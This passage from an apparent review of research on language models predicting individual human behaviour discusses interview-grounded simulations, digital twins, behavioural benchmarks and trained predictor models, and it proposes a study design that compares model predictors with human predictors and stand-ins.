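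The best-known result is that these simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a simulation gave the participant's own answer 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses, this does not mean that the simulations got 85% of the answers right. A score of 100% would not mean perfect prediction either, because a simulation could match a participant's answers more often than the participant repeats them.

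The scale also starts well above zero. The questions had 3.7 answer options on average, and random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, which already counts as 33% after the division. Park and colleagues compared the interviews with two shorter descriptions:

| Information about the participant | Accuracy relative to retest agreement | Approximate raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 33% | 27% |
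| A paragraph the participant wrote | 70% | 57% |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 71% | 58% |
| Two-hour interview | 85% | 69% |

The interview was thus worth about 11 percentage points of raw accuracy over four demographic facts.

Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. In this version, the interview simulations were right 69.4% of the time, halfway between the 59.3% for always predicting the most common answer and the 79.5% for retest agreement. On the normalised scale, always predicting the most common answer would score 75%.

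In the 2024 version, interviews appeared to be more useful than the participants' answers to other survey questions. With the newer model, the two were equally useful, and combining them added about three points. Accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript.

### What a human reader might have scored

The study did not ask people to read the interviews and predict the participants' answers. The 85% figure compares the model's answers with those participants gave when they answered the questions again, and the demographic baseline compares one model prompt with another. Neither shows whether 69% is a good score for someone who has read a transcript of about 12,000 words.

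The model's score could be good or poor. According to the revised paper, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Suppose a human reader gets 90% of the stated answers right, 80% of the ones that need inference, and 59% of the rest by guessing the most common answer. That reader scores about 71%, slightly above the model. If the reader gets only 65% of the inferences right, the score falls to about 65%, below the model. These success rates are invented but plausible, and whether the reader or the model scores higher depends on them.

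Comparing the model with human readers would also help explain its mistakes. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), which studied survey comments about live events, gives the example of a fan who rates an event 10 out of 10 and then writes about the parking. Both answers are honest, but it is hard to infer the rating from the comment. The paper argues that if human readers can't tell from the text what respondents meant, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match the respondents' ratings exactly. But if people succeeded where the model failed, the text must have contained information that the model missed.

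Outside researchers can't easily add this control because the interviews are sensitive and Park and colleagues have not released them. Several of the study's researchers have co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though the data collection and first analyses came before the company. An independent test with human readers would be especially valuable.

### Traits are easier than choices

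The interviews helped with some kinds of prediction much more than others. In the revised study, participants rated themselves on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on a scale from 1 to 5. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave a mean error of 0.65, as did simulations that used only demographics. The interviews reduced this to 0.57, and interviews combined with survey answers reduced it to 0.47. The participants' retest error was 0.30.

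In the economic games, none of this information reduced the error, even when the model had read two hours of a participant's life story. Participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. With every game scored from 0 to 1, all the simulations had mean errors between 0.27 and 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21 on average, so their behaviour was fairly stable.

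Park and colleagues attribute this to the simulated players' tendency to maximise their earnings. Earlier studies found similar excess rationality in predictions about gambles. Park and colleagues also suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested a similar idea. After an interview with a language model, participants answered 25 questions about dilemmas and completed two personality questionnaires, and a second model predicted their answers from different parts of the transcript. The paper concluded that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies".

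### Digital twins in new studies

A digital twin is a model that has detailed data about a real person and answers in that person's place. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested such twins in 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, hiring by algorithm and luxury goods. Each person had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and GPT-4.1 received all of those answers. In total, 1,784 people and their twins took part, and the researchers compared their responses on 164 outcomes.

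They scored accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a guess of 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This score can be high without any skill. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
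|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers added nothing significant to the accuracy that demographics alone achieved, and only 0.014 to that of a model with no personal information. They did raise the correlation, though it remained weak. (The correlation in the third row isn't zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

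As in the contest over personality items, predictions can rank people more accurately without getting any closer to the true values. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. That pair would be more useful for finding out who feels less in control, but no better for predicting either person's rating.

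Noise in people's answers can't account for much of the weakness of the correlation. Even if the average outcome had a reliability of only 0.40, correcting for it would raise the correlation from 0.197 to about 0.31. The choice of model doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better overall, and the best version, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, had a correlation of 0.232.

The twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.175 on average from those of a model given no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In studies with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to get everything right. They reproduced the result of a well-known experiment in which people tend to stick with a default option, but not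 that of a new experiment on the same effect, which suggests that leakage helped them reproduce the well-known one.

*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), published in *Science News* that September, appears to report on the same study and concludes that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them. Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how well the twins would perform, and the experts were generally wrong. The study shows that the twins added little to demographics. It doesn't show that a person with the same 500 answers would have done better, because it didn't ask people to predict the participants' answers.

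### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Park and colleagues reproduced part of this failure with Claude Opus 5.5, then reversed it by adding interview and survey data. Simulations that used only demographics matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Simulations that used both interview and survey data matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. Detailed information can therefore move a model's answers away from its defaults and closer to the individual's.

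The results probably differ mainly because Park and colleagues' models had information closer to what they were predicting. Those models predicted answers to a broad social survey from a broad interview and from other answers to the same survey. The twins were tested on new studies, often on topics that their 500 answers didn't cover. The studies also used different scores and models, which may also explain the difference.

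*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark built on interviews with specific people, separates the two tasks more directly. A model first infers what a participant currently believes, then predicts how that participant will respond when the situation changes. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) gives the results for 54 people and 1,742 test items on subjects such as universal health care, public surveillance and housing density. The best score was 77.6% on current beliefs and 68.6% on new situations. When asked again two weeks later, participants agreed with their earlier answers 85.7% of the time.

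Having an interview still raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews did not reliably help, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% with more conversation. On health care, when GPT-4o predicted that a person's view would change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time, but it was right about whether a change would happen only 49.4% of the time. A person's general leanings may be enough to predict the direction of a change, but predicting whether she will change her view at all requires knowing how strong a reason she needs.

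Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable variation between people was specific to particular questions. They also measured how much of this question-specific variation each predictor recovered. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. GPT-4.1-mini, given the person's answers to other questions, recovered 10%, and models further trained on such data recovered less. People are therefore much more predictable than the twins' results suggest, but a general profile leaves out most of the information that makes them predictable. It is unknown whether a human reader could recover more than 10% from the same profile.

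Some people are harder to predict than others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Part of this difference may come from how consistently people answer, rather than from bias in the model. In the revised interview study, participants' consistency differed by 3.5 percentage points between the most and least consistent education groups. The accuracy of simulations based on demographics differed by 6.9 points between education groups, which is more than consistency could easily explain. For simulations based on interviews and surveys, the difference was only 2.7 points.

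### From one task to another

A person's earlier choices may predict their later ones better than their self-descriptions do. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) collected decisions from 601 people, each of whom did tasks from two of four families. In bandit tasks, people choose repeatedly among options and learn from experience which give the best rewards. Trade-off tasks involve risk or delay, structure tasks involve learning categories and estimating values, and social tasks involve cooperation and fairness.

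The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data from earlier psychology experiments, using the same method as Centaur. They then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from a description of that task and a record of the same person doing another. The resulting model, Cross-Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than the first model, even when the two tasks came from different families.

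A better score could come simply from seeing how anyone does such tasks. To rule this out, Asano and colleagues replaced the person's record with somebody else's, or left it out. These are the log losses, where lower is better:

| Tasks to predict | Own record | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Trade-off | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
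| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The person's own record helped most in every task family, so the model did use information about the individual. The benefit was largest in trade-off tasks, where replacing someone else's record with the person's own raised the probability the model typically gave to the actual choice from 42% to 45%. In structure tasks, switching to the person's own record made almost no difference, and most of the improvement over having no record came from seeing any record, even someone else's.

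These gains are small partly because the model always had the person's earlier choices in the same task, even when it had no record from another task. A record from another task would probably matter most for the first few choices, which an average over the whole task doesn't show.

Cross-Centaur was less impressive on tasks that Asano and colleagues had left out of its further training. It still beat its predecessor on 9 of the 12, but usually by less than 0.01. In one bandit task, its predictions also varied less from person to person than people's actual results did, much as the twins' answers had.

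They compare models with each other, but swapping in a stranger's record would work equally well as a control for human predictors. If human predictors did no better with the right person's record than with a stranger's, their accuracy would have to come from general knowledge of how people behave.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

A friend or spouse knows things about a person that no transcript contains. The tests of interviews and twins compared recorded answers, and *Identity from the Outside* notes that the 85% result involved no judges who knew the participants well. Friends and spouses would be harder to match than strangers, though their advantage would come from what they know, not necessarily from greater skill at prediction.

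The classic comparison of this kind, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), predates today's language models. It used a statistical model to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The model's predictions correlated 0.56 on average with people's self-reported scores, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of a friend or other acquaintance. The model needed about 10 likes to match a work colleague, 70 to match a friend or roommate, 150 to match a family member and 300 to match a spouse. Spouses, at 0.58, were about as accurate as the model was on average.

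The friends knew the person from daily life but didn't study the list of likes, and they gave their judgments on a short questionnaire. The model had learned from thousands of other users how likes relate to questionnaire scores, and the test was to predict those scores. The result shows that a digital record can be as informative as a close relationship about how someone describes themselves, but not that the model would beat a spouse at predicting what that person does.

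For predicting actions, a few relevant facts can help more than a long acquaintance or a large file. Students in the voting study that Dunning describes reached a correlation of 0.48 from five facts about each stranger, while the twins averaged 0.197 with more than 500 answers. But the five facts were about what was being predicted and most of the 500 answers were not, so the comparison doesn't show that people predict better than models. A model might have done just as well with the same five facts.

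The interview simulations' correlation of 0.83 on the Big Five, from the revised interview study, also can't be compared directly with a spouse's 0.58, because the two figures measure different things. Youyou and colleagues compared people with one another on each trait, so a predictor had to know who is more outgoing than whom to score well. Park and colleagues compared the five traits within each person. Most people rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a predictor that gives everyone the same profile can do well on that measure without being able to tell any two people apart. Predictions from demographics alone reached 0.73 on it.

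## Tests against behavioural records alone

In most tests of language models as predictors, as in the studies of interviews and digital twins, researchers compare a model's output with a behavioural record and don't ask people to make the same predictions. Such tests are cheap to run, so they can cover dozens of models and thousands of questions. They can show which of two models is closer to the record, whether a model beats a simple rule, and what kind of mistakes it makes, but not whether a person would have done better. They place a model on a scale that runs from the accuracy of a simple rule to the limit set by noise in the record. A human predictor could fall anywhere on that scale, or even below the simple rule.

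### Improvement over a uniform guess

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including attitude surveys, gambles and moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model predicts how a group of participants divided. Its score depends on how much closer it comes to the real distribution than a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

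score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance).

The model's distance and the uniform guess's distance are both total variation distances. If 70% of people chose A and 30% chose B, the uniform guess is 0.2 away. A model that predicts 60% for A is 0.1 away and scores 50, while one that predicts 40% is 0.3 away and scores −50. When people split evenly, the uniform guess is exactly right and the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance across the whole dataset.

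The test covered 45 models, all from spring 2025 or earlier. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which means its predictions were roughly 59% as far from the truth as a uniform guess that gives every answer the same probability. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than the uniform guess. Larger models did better, but reasoning before answering made little difference.

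People can also score far below 100 on this scale, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.8 is not necessarily poor. We can work out what people would have scored in Meister and colleagues' study, where they estimated how groups had answered. On the American survey questions, with only the group named, people would have scored about 22 for their own group and 15 for other groups, and GPT-4 would have scored 52. On the book ratings, people would have scored −26 and −22, and GPT-4 −11, so a model with a negative score can still be ahead of people. These results don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat people on SimBench, because most of SimBench's questions are different.

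Models did best on questions about opinions and self-descriptions, and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about conspiracy theories, Machiavellian attitudes and how funny jokes are, even the best models often did worse than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that the training that makes chatbots helpful and harmless also makes them bad at reproducing views that are unusual or frowned upon. The poor results on jokes may simply be due to widely spread ratings, which would make the uniform guess close to the truth and hard to beat.

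Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divided questions. This fits the earlier finding that later training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. But they read the untuned models' predictions from token probabilities and had the tuned models state percentages, so some of the difference may come from how the predictions were collected.

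### Recent models and the noise in the record

*BehaviorBench* tests newer models, including some released in July 2026. Most of its 12 tasks use either moves in economic games or answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire. In three tasks, the model predicts which of five answers a person gave to one item.

| Information about the person | Best accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 32.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
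| Answers to the earlier items | 43.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Answers to the other 49 items | 49.0% | Claude Opus 5 |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but that is a very weak baseline. In the earlier example with five options, always guessing the most common answer was right 40% of the time. Depending on how people's answers were split on these items, an accuracy of 32.4% could therefore be close to the ceiling or lower than a rule that ignores the person would achieve. The rise from 32.4% to 49.0% is more informative because it shows that the models can use a person's other answers.

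In the games, the best model's predictions of a player's next move were off by an average of 17.7 points out of 100 when its input included the earlier rounds. The smallest average error was 24.8 points when the input included only the player's moves in other games.

One of the games nearly provides a human comparison. In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the group's average wins, so playing well requires predicting other people. The best models won 17% of sessions against recorded human players. That figure is hard to interpret without the group size, because equally good players would each win 25% of the time in a group of four and 10% in a group of ten. The models also saw the group's average from each earlier round, whereas the human players are described as being told only whether they had won.

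For whole distributions, BehaviorBench estimates the noise in the record. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples from the recorded answers, with replacement and each the same size as the record, and averaged their Wasserstein distances from the record. The best model's distance on each task was on average 4.6 times this noise floor. The multiple ranged from 1.3 for predicting a questionnaire answer from the other 49 to about 9 for predicting a first move from other games.

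At 4.6 times the noise floor, the models' errors are much too large to be sampling noise, but the multiple alone doesn't measure how well the models predict, because it also depends on sample size. With four times as many people in the record, the noise floor would halve and the multiple would roughly double, even with the same model. Human predictors would probably also be well above the floor, since reaching it requires estimating the population's distribution about as accurately as the survey does. The multiple is also based on simulated distributions, and most general models do better when they state the shares directly.

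### Too little variety

Simulated samples often vary less than real ones. BehaviorBench compares the standard deviation of models' answers with that of people's, and also ranks the models by how often they beat one another at predicting individuals and at matching distributions. Here are five of the 20 models:

| Model | Rank for individuals | Rank for distributions | Spread relative to people's |
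|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur-70B | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

The spread of the general models' answers was only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human spread. A researcher who uses these answers as a simulated sample will underestimate how much people differ and overestimate standardised effects.

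For predictions about individuals, however, a narrow spread can be correct. If a predictor states each person's expected answer given what it knows, and its predictions have a correlation of r with the real answers, then their standard deviation is r times that of the answers. A predictor that makes perfect use of information allowing a correlation of 0.6 therefore has 0.6 of the human spread, and varying its predictions more would only add errors. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 5, which has the narrowest spread in the table, ranks first for individuals, while Centaur, which has nearly the full human spread, ranks 18th.

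Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of accuracy as they gave models more facts about each person. Their framework, ReliMap, covers party preference, attitudes to immigration, religious views and Chinese social media users' reactions to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. More facts usually improved both the predictions for individuals and the predicted overall distribution, but in 26% of the steps one improved while the other got worse.

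In one case, the question was what effect immigrants have on the country. When a large Qwen3 model received 25% of the available facts instead of 12.5%, its accuracy for individuals rose by about 9% in relative terms. The distribution of its answers changed as follows:

| Answer | Real share | Model, 12.5% of facts | Model, 25% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
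| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

The total variation distance rose from 0.197 to 0.218. The model made fewer "quite bad" predictions, which brought that share closer to the truth, but it now predicted "quite good" for too many people. The second version is the better choice for predicting individuals, though the first is better for estimating the division of opinion.

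Simulating more people doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the distance from the real distribution levelled off after about 50 to 100 simulated people, whereas for random samples of real respondents it kept falling towards zero as the samples grew. Simulating 10,000 people would therefore give a precise estimate of the model's distribution, which would still differ from the real one.

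### Reactions to social media posts

Surveys and laboratory games are easy to score, but many users of these models want to predict what people do online. In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) showed 56 posts to 1,511 people in Serbia. Participants could say they would like, dislike, comment on or share each post, or not react. Twenty-seven models then received a description of each participant and predicted that person's reactions.

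On average, the models predicted 70.7% of the reactions correctly, with each of the five scored separately. Always predicting that none of the five will occur does better, at 79.3%, because most people don't do most of these things. Only 2.8% of responses included sharing, for example, so predicting that nobody ever shares is right 97.2% of the time.

For a harder test, the researchers then kept only the cases where the participant had chosen like or dislike, and four of the models had to predict which. Participants chose like in 69.7% of these cases, so always predicting "like" would have been more accurate than GPT-5.2, the best model, which was right 67.0% of the time. However, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 61.5% of the dislikes, and always predicting "like" would identify none, so its lower overall accuracy doesn't mean it had learned nothing.

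For this reason, Bojić and colleagues preferred the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes when both are coded as 1 or 0. A predictor that ignores the person and the post scores 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0.296, but a simple text classifier scored 0.360. The classifier was a logistic regression on weighted counts of the words in the participant's description and the post.

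Bojić and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2's more sophisticated processing added nothing beyond a basic representation of the text. This conclusion is too strong, because the classifier had trained on some of the participants' reactions, while GPT-5.2 had seen none. If the held-out posts differed between participants, the classifier could also have learned which posts were generally popular. The result shows that a researcher who already has some reactions from the same study should try a simple classifier first. Without those reactions she can't train a classifier, and a language model may be the best option.

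The classifier also had a much better Brier score, 0.200 against 0.329, which the researchers interpret as better calibration. But GPT-5.2 gave answers without probabilities, so its Brier score equals its error rate of 33%. Predicting a 69.7% chance of a like every time would score about 0.211, nearly as good as the classifier's. Asking GPT-5.2 for probabilities would make the comparison fairer.

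More information about the participant barely helped. In the like-or-dislike test, GPT-5.2 was about as accurate with demographics alone as with a full description that included attitudes and habits. It did somewhat better when the description covered the topic of the post (68.5% against 65.5%), so relevance again mattered more than quantity. It also predicted reactions to positive posts more accurately than reactions to negative ones (71.9% against 61.1%), which makes it less reliable for a company trying to anticipate a backlash.

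These reactions were survey answers, and people might react differently in a real feed, where they scroll quickly and can see what their friends have liked.

### What shoppers click next

*OPeRA* (2025) includes records of 527 actual online shopping sessions, with an average of about 11 actions each. At each step, a model predicts the shopper's next action from their profile, their earlier actions and the reasons for them, and the web pages they saw.

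*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used real customer data to test models of that time on a similar task. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 11.86% of actions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.69%. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's action exactly, down to the words of a search or the product clicked. Predicting "men's running shoes" when the customer searched for "running shoes men" counted as wrong.

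According to the study, the models may also have lacked information that the customers had. Someone shopping for a birthday present, for example, knows whose birthday it is. A person given the same log would lack that information too and might do no better than 12%, or might recognise from the earlier clicks that the customer was about to buy. Accuracy of 12% is too low for a simulation that needs to reproduce each step, but it isn't evidence that the models predict shoppers' actions less accurately than people would.

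### Models trained on behavioural data

Like Centaur, the Socrates family of models learned from behavioural data, in its case social science surveys and experiments. Centaur and Socrates both tend to be better at reproducing the overall responses of a population than at predicting those of an individual.

In BehaviorBench, one version of Socrates matched the distribution of people's first moves in games more closely than any of the other 19 models. But when it predicted questionnaire answers from a person's earlier ones, it was right 23.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the best model. It also failed to give a usable answer in one of the games, so its training may have damaged its ability to follow instructions.

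Part of the weakness on individuals could come from how these models select their answers. A model that has learned to choose as participants do will vary its answers, which lowers its accuracy even if it simulates participants perfectly. Scoring Centaur and Socrates on their most probable answers would show how well they can predict individuals.

Training a model on behavioural data also doesn't guarantee better predictions about groups on unfamiliar questions. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, while the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model it was built on scored 16.6.

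BehaviorBench trained two general models on about 650,000 examples from games, questionnaires and research papers. The models' scores improved by 46% to 63% on distributions but only 4% to 12% on individuals. This makes sense because a model can match a distribution by learning how people answer in general, while predicting individuals requires learning how they differ. Similarly, Cross-Centaur gained only a little from a person's record in another task.

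In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe Chiron, which they built from an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They trained it to measure psychological traits from a person's records, predict answers withheld from those records, and reproduce the results of published experiments. Because the raw data from experiments are rarely public, they created artificial participants whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects.

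Across 29 kinds of behaviour, mostly questionnaire answers, Chiron predicted 50.4% of individuals' responses correctly. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash predicted between 39.3% and 41.8% correctly. But in four areas left out of its prediction training, Chiron's accuracy was 39.1%, about 2 percentage points ahead of the best of the other models.

Much of Chiron's larger lead in familiar areas may therefore come from having learned how people usually answer those questionnaires. Ye and colleagues compared Chiron only with other language models, not with a rule that always predicts each question's most common answer. Such a rule would also benefit from these usual answers, so comparing Chiron with it would show how much Chiron infers about the individual.

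Chiron's advantage was clearer on 15 experiments that Ye and colleagues had kept out of training. It predicted the direction of 90.5% of 42 effects, while the other models predicted between 78.6% and 83.3%. Its average error in effect size was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the three frontier models, whose simulated participants varied too little.

Chiron was also less likely than the others to predict a significant effect. In 53 comparisons, it correctly identified 14 cases where the human data showed no significant effect, while the others identified between 2 and 5. But it found only 20 of the significant effects, while the others found 29 to 31. In total, Chiron was right in 34 comparisons, about as many as the others. It is more suitable for researchers who want to avoid false leads than for those who want to find every effect.

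### New experimental designs

A model that reproduces familiar experiments may fail when the rules change, and researchers usually want predictions for rules that nobody has tried. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of game. In public-goods games, players decide how much to put into a shared account that benefits everyone. In the bargaining games, three people trade chips whose values are private. In the money-request games, a player asks for a sum and can earn a bonus that depends on what another player asks for.

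Na and colleagues used a language model to score earlier players, based on their records, from 0 to 10 on features taken from the research literature. Another model then simulated players with these scores. The researchers chose the single feature that most improved the match with human results and tested it on new participants playing under new rules.

A score of 0 means the simulation was no closer to the human results than an uninformed reference, such as players who choose at random. A score of 100 means it was as close as another sample of human players would typically be.

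| Game | No profile | Best single feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

One well-chosen fact about a player's behaviour did at least as well as a full profile, and much better than no profile. In the public-goods games, the best fact was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. In bargaining, it was a tendency to propose trades of many chips at once, and in the money requests, it was sensitivity to the payoffs. The best of three general-purpose collections of personas scored only 18.6 in the public-goods games. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that in three of their tasks, about a fifth of the facts carried half of the predictive information.

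The scores have wide margins of error (for example, 37.6 to 68.1 for the best feature in the public-goods games). The result for money requests also pools games with the same bonus rule, so a simulation could get the overall mix of requests right while assigning them to the wrong games. Profiles from one kind of game did not reliably help simulate another, and sometimes made the simulation less accurate than using no profile.

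A score of 100 on this scale is what the second group of players would get by playing the games, not by predicting the results, so it doesn't measure how well people predict. People who read the new rules and predicted the results might score 90, or they might do worse than the uninformed reference, as Milgram's students probably would have. The simulations' scores of 65 to 78 could be well above or well below what an experienced economist would score with the same records of earlier games.

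## How to design a fair comparison

A poor score can come from the model, from the way the researcher asked, or from behaviour that is hard for anyone to predict. One well-designed study can tell these apart. Suppose a researcher writes 60 new everyday choices with two options each, such as a cash refund or a larger one in store credit. She recruits 400 adults from one panel, has each of them write a paragraph about themselves, and assigns them at random to act, to predict or to stand in for someone else. With a retest and a language model, the study has six arms:

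| Arm | Who takes part | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 people | make the 60 choices, with real consequences |
| Retest | the same 200 people | make the choices again two weeks later |
| Human predictors | 100 other people | read an actor's paragraph and say what the actor chose |
| Human stand-ins | another 100 people | read the paragraph and choose as if they were the actor |
| Model predictor | a language model | same as the human predictors |
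| Model stand-in | the same model | same as the human stand-ins |

Each human predictor and each stand-in covers two actors, so each of these arms produces one answer for each of the actors' 12,000 choices. The model also gives one answer per choice in each of its arms. The human predictors and the model then estimate what share of all the actors picked each option.

Most published tests compare one of the model's arms with the actors' choices and stop there. The other arms let the researcher break the error down:

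| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| human predictors and model predictor | the model's predictive skill relative to people's |
| human predictors and human stand-ins | what people lose by answering in someone's place |
| model predictor and model stand-in | what the model loses by doing so |
| actors and retest | how much people's own choices change |

The human predictors are the most important addition. Without them, it is easy to compare the model with an imagined person who makes no mistakes, a habit that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls "anthropofabulation", following Buckner. The need for human stand-ins is less obvious, but people also find it hard to play someone else, so we can learn little from how much worse the model does in role-play until we know how much worse people do.

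### Three invented results

On every question in these three examples, 60% of the actors chose one option and 40% chose the other. The first six rows show how often each arm, or a simple rule, matched the actors' original choices. The last two rows show the total variation distance between the model's version of the group and the real group.

| | Weak model | Unpredictable behaviour | Good predictor, poor stand-in |
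|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner option | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Retest | 85% | 52% | 85% |
| Human predictors | 74% | 59% | 74% |
| Human stand-ins | 70% | 52% | 70% |
| Model predictor | 62% | 60% | 75% |
| Model stand-in | 59% | 52% | 61% |
| Shares the model states | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Shares among the model's stand-in answers | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The weak model scores 12 points below people who read the same paragraphs, so the paragraphs contained information that it failed to use. It scores only 2 points above a rule that ignores the paragraphs. Answering in someone else's place lowers the model's score by 3 points and people's by 4, so role-play is not the main problem.

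When the behaviour is unpredictable, nobody beats the simple rule. In the retest, 52% of answers matched the first ones, as would happen if every actor picked the more common option with probability 0.6 each time, so the actors don't differ in any lasting way that a paragraph could reveal. If a paper reported only the model's stand-in answers, this would look like the model's worst result of the three, although a perfect simulator would also score 52%. The model also predicts the group's overall behaviour almost exactly.

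If the retest had come out at 90% and everything else had stayed the same, the actors' choices would be stable, and the predictors would be missing whatever determined them. The researcher should then collect better information about each person, which would be a waste of money at 52%.

The good predictor is about as accurate as people until it has to role-play the person whose behaviour it is predicting. Its accuracy then falls by 14 points, while people's falls by 4, so role-play lowers its accuracy by 10 points more than theirs. When role-playing, it chooses the more common option 85% of the time instead of 60%. A researcher can still use its predictions and its estimates of the share of people who would choose each option, but shouldn't use its role-played answers as a simulated sample.

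*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-level performance, which matches people's scores, from human-like performance, which also matches their errors, doubts and disagreements. The model only has to be human-level in the arm where it predicts what people will do, but in the arm where it stands in for them it has to be human-like, including where people choose badly.

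### Giving both sides the same task

The most basic control when comparing human and model predictors is to give both the same information. Otherwise, the gap in their accuracy partly reflects the extra information one of them had. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, language models read Taiwanese respondents' answers to 28 survey questions and predicted their answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a random forest. But the random forest had trained on about 960 people's answers to the questions it was predicting, while the language models had seen no such examples, so the 6-point gap reflects differences in both method and data.

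Instructions and practice also count as information. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a dispute over nested sentences, in which a verb has to agree with a noun several clauses away. People did better than language models in the original experiment, but they had received training and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. When Lampinen (2024) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than people had been given.

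People and the model should also be asked to predict the same thing. Otherwise, people who give their own opinion may do worse than a model that estimates the average, as happened in the first study of everyday norms. Predictions should be scored against what people did, which a benchmark's official answers don't always reflect. Ying and colleagues gave questions from nine AI benchmarks to 117 people, who agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance.

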